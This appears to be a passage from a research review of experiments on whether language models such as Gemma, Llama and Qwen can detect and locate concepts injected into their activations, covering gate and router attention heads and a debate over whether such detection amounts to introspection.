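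Whether the manipulation is clean depends on the claim being tested. The result supports the claim that trained reluctance hides some of what Gemma registers, because a greater willingness to say "yes" is the expected mechanism. That willingness is a confounder, however, if the claim is that Gemma became better at distinguishing injected from normal runs. The original circuit still seems to work, since layer 45 remains the most important layer and the gates still respond to injections. But some carriers became less closely associated with detection, so the altered model may also use other routes.

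In a related experiment, Macar and colleagues targeted denial more directly by using DPO to train five models, including Gemma, on about 1,000 pairs in which the preferred reply affirmed having internal states and the rejected one denied it. This raised detection in four of the five at strength 2 while keeping false positives near zero. Training on emotional language mainly raised false positives, and training on cautious language had no effect. Learning to talk in an introspective style therefore doesn't fully explain the improvement.

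### Gate heads and router heads

In September 2026, Zou and colleagues traced a similar division of labour through attention heads, without using transcoders. Their models had to say which of ten labelled positions contained an injected concept, or answer "none". Averaged over six sets of labels, Qwen3 4B chose the right position in 54 percent of runs with an injection, Llama 3.1 8B in 44 percent and Gemma 3 12B in 66 percent. These figures cover only concepts that Zou and colleagues had selected because the models located them well.

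In each model, they trained a search to find the 32 middle-layer heads that most changed the choice between "none" and a position when patched together. They call these gate heads, which are different components from the gate features in Gemma 3 27B. They searched separately for heads that create position reports and heads that suppress them, and at least half of the heads were the same in both searches.

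In a later layer, one or two router heads help select the position. After an injection, these heads attend more to the token just after the altered one. When Zou and colleagues redirected that attention to a different candidate, the models usually changed their answer. Llama, for example, named the new position in 70 percent of trials and the true one in 4 percent.

The researchers then patched both groups at once. The table gives the percentage of "none" answers.

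| | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 89.4 | 62.8 | 87.8 |
| Injected run | 37.7 | 25.3 | 23.8 |
| Injected run, gate heads blocked | 81.5 | 60.7 | 80.7 |
| Injected run, gate heads blocked, router heads from an injected run | 76.3 | 53.9 | 73.7 |

With the gate off, the models mostly answer "none" even though the router heads still carry a position. Knowing where the injection happened is therefore not enough to produce a report. In another test, the gate heads' values came from an injection at one position and the router heads' values from an injection at another. All three models named the router's position in about 38 to 40 percent of trials and the gate's in 3 to 5 percent.

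The main weakness is that Zou and colleagues searched for heads that affect the choice between "none" and a position, so finding some is not surprising. The effect carried over to concepts and sets of labels not used in the search, so it isn't an accident of the original examples. But the heads might help determine whether *any* item on a list answers a question. An experimenter could test this by giving the model ten words and asking which is a fruit, with "none" as an allowed answer. If turning the gate off also made the model answer "none" when the list included an apple, the gate's role would be broader than reporting injections.

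#### How a change is read

To find out why the models locate some concepts better than others, Zou and colleagues also compared how different injections changed the keys, the vectors that attention heads match against their queries. The main change was only 8 to 22 percent larger for well-located concepts, but the gate heads' queries matched it 20 to 80 percent more strongly. The strength of the match therefore seems to matter more than the size of the change.

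Tests with random vectors of the same length support this. With digits in their usual order as labels, the models found the right position in 48 to 84 percent of trials with concept vectors, but in 0 to 7 percent with random ones. Zou and colleagues take this as evidence against a general anomaly detector. The comparison favours the concept vectors, however, because the researchers had selected only those for success.

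### Why early injections are easier to locate

Llama 3.1 8B locates only early injections, seemingly because it needs many layers to form an answer and must finish before the signal becomes too weak. Hahami and colleagues found that the part of the change along the injected vector shrinks roughly exponentially across layers.

Fading alone can't explain the pattern, because a late injection has less time to fade before the model answers. The need for enough later layers must explain most of it. Zou and colleagues' results suggest a more specific reason. In the same Llama model, the router head is in layer 17, counting from zero, so an injection made after that layer can't affect it. All three of their models also did best with very early injections, at layer 0 or 3.

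Hahami and colleagues measured where attention went and when the answer became readable, but they did not block either step. Zou and colleagues changed the router's attention and saw the answer change, which is better evidence that the model uses this route.

This account also helps explain why detection in Gemma 3 27B works best with injections in the middle layers. To locate an altered sentence, the model has to carry information from that sentence to the place where it answers. In Gemma, features at the last token of the prompt respond one layer after the injection, which suggests that the vector was already present at that token. Detection may therefore rely less on attention and need fewer layers than locating a sentence does.

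### What a traced route leaves open

Tracing a route can show that a report depends on a change in the model's activations, but Singh and colleagues argue that it doesn't show that the model represents its own state. They give the example of a rule that reports tampering whenever an activation vector is long enough. This rule would pass every mediation test, because blocking the feature that measures length would stop the report and transplanting it would create one. Yet the model could follow the rule without representing itself, just as a metal strip can bend in the heat and close a switch without representing temperature.

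The issue is whether the model's reports come from first-order or second-order processing. A first-order process performs the task, while a second-order process represents something about that processing, such as whether an answer was a guess. Ferrara points out that psychophysicists have spent four decades separating how well people perform a task from how well they can tell whether they got it right.

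Singh and colleagues compare the difference to that between an ordinary computer program and a reflective one. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, for instance by adding a price to a tax. A reflective program can also get descriptions of those values, such as which variables it holds and their types, and act on those descriptions. A language model always uses its activations, but it is an open question whether it also represents them *as* its activations.

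Even privileged access doesn't show that a model represents its own thinking. Felix Binder and colleagues trained models to predict properties of their own answers, and the models did so better than other models could. Singh and colleagues note that a model could do this by working out its answer and checking the property. If asked whether its answer would be an even number, it could compute the number and check. Other models would lack that computation, but it wouldn't require the model to represent its own thinking.

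Zou and colleagues reply that anomaly detection can be the first stage of introspection. On their view, detecting a change inside the model counts as introspective access if the report depends on the change, the influence stays internal, and the model doesn't translate the change directly into an answer. They argue that the gate-off result shows the last condition is met, because the models can carry information about the position of an injection without reporting it.

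The result counts against a direct translation, but a two-stage process can still be first-order. A burglar alarm, for example, may have sensors that register which room someone has entered and a switch that arms the siren. Turning the switch off silences the alarm while the sensors keep working, and no part of the system represents the alarm's own state. The reply is stronger against the view that anomaly detection and introspection are alternatives, because a system that monitored itself would also need a way to notice changes.

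Singh and colleagues ask whether the model uses the detector for other tasks, and also suggest checking what else the detector responds to. A representation of "my processing is abnormal" should respond to many kinds of abnormality, not just a simple cue such as length. Zou and colleagues' random vectors are already evidence against a rule based on length alone in their task, but a detector tuned to particular directions would also pass that test.

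So far, the evidence for wider use is negative. The trained vector that made Gemma better at reporting injections lowered its detection of prefilled text from 36.3 to 16.1 percent. When a hint had changed its answer to a question from a general knowledge test, Gemma mentioned the hint 21.5 percent of the time with the vector and 37.5 percent without it. The vector also made its replies about half as long, and Macar and colleagues think it mainly makes Gemma more assertive. They trained the vector only to improve reports of injections, so its failure on other tasks doesn't show that Gemma lacks a general monitor. But the results give no sign that the circuit for detecting injections is part of one.
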